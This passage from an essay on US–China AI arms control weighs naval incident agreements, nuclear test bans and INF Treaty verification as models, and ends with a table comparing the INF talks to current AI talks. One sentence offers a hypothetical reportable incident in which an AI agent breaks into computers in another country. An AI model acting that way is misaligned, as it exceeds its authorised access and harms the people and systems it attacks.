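But a line is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The navies also had the advantage that both crews in a collision knew it had happened, whereas after an AI incident, only the company responsible may know, and it might not tell even its own government.

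The naval agreement seems the better model because it set rules of conduct and gave the navies regular meetings to discuss breaches. The United States and China could do both for AI. In one of the works Hatz reviews, Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report. Officials could start with a short list of events, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, and meet once a year to discuss the cases.

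There is less reason to expect such a channel to lead to limits. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban less than two months after the hotline agreement, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. Washington and Moscow did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972.

### Whether AI is too different

According to Hatz, critics of nuclear comparisons object that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. They also argue that governments do not agree on AI's dangers the way they agreed on the dangers of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

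Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why technologies with many uses are hard to inspect. A missile silo is easy to recognise from above and has little to do with civilian industry. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look closely and may see trade secrets. A large AI data centre is as conspicuous as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many uses.

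One reply, suggested by some of the works Hatz reviews, is to limit particular military abilities that both sides would rather not face, instead of AI in general. Hickey concludes from the INF Treaty that governments should make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. Inspectors at Votkinsk had to rely on a 20 cm difference that the missiles' designers had not intended as an aid to inspection. Chip designers could create a difference on purpose, for example by making chips that run finished models but cannot train new ones. Scher and Thiergart want developers to start work on this option early.

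The speed of AI is a harder problem. Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly when they had the political will. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed most of the technical methods as unfinished. Daley recalls that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban, and AI negotiators do not have that long.

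AI may also differ strategically from nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's knowledge that the other could destroy it, regardless of exactly how many weapons each had. If a country expects its lead in AI to give it lasting dominance, it has little reason to accept limits, though nobody knows whether such dominance is possible. This argument applies less to accidents and terrorism, which could harm both countries whichever is ahead.

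Hatz answers the critics that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ, because it can show which policies will not work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses nuclear arms control as its main precedent because of the scale of the danger, but argues that traditional arms control is unprepared for military AI. The INF Treaty comparison is most useful in this way, as a list of what Washington and Beijing would have to supply or replace if they wanted more than a channel.

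| Condition | INF talks | US–China AI talks, December 2026 | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed negotiating task | Reduce particular missiles | Exchange views and set up an incident channel | Partial |
| Countable object | Missiles and launchers | Chips, but no agreement to count them, and totals reveal less as algorithms improve | Partial |
| Specific proposal on the table for years | Zero option, from 1981 | Researchers' drafts, but no government proposal for limits | Absent |
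| Leader willing to concede more and able to overrule opponents | Gorbachev | Trump and Xi may have the authority but have offered no limits | Absent |
| Separation from the blocking dispute | SDI, from February 1987 | Chip controls excluded from the talks, but hard to exclude from a treaty on computing power | Partial |
| Acceptance of inspectors | Yes, after Stockholm | No public offer from either side | Absent |
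| State ownership | Governments owned the missiles | Companies own most of the chips and leading models | Absent |
| Pressure from cost, allies and the public | Strong, though different on each side | Growing public concern, but strong commercial reasons to continue | Partial |
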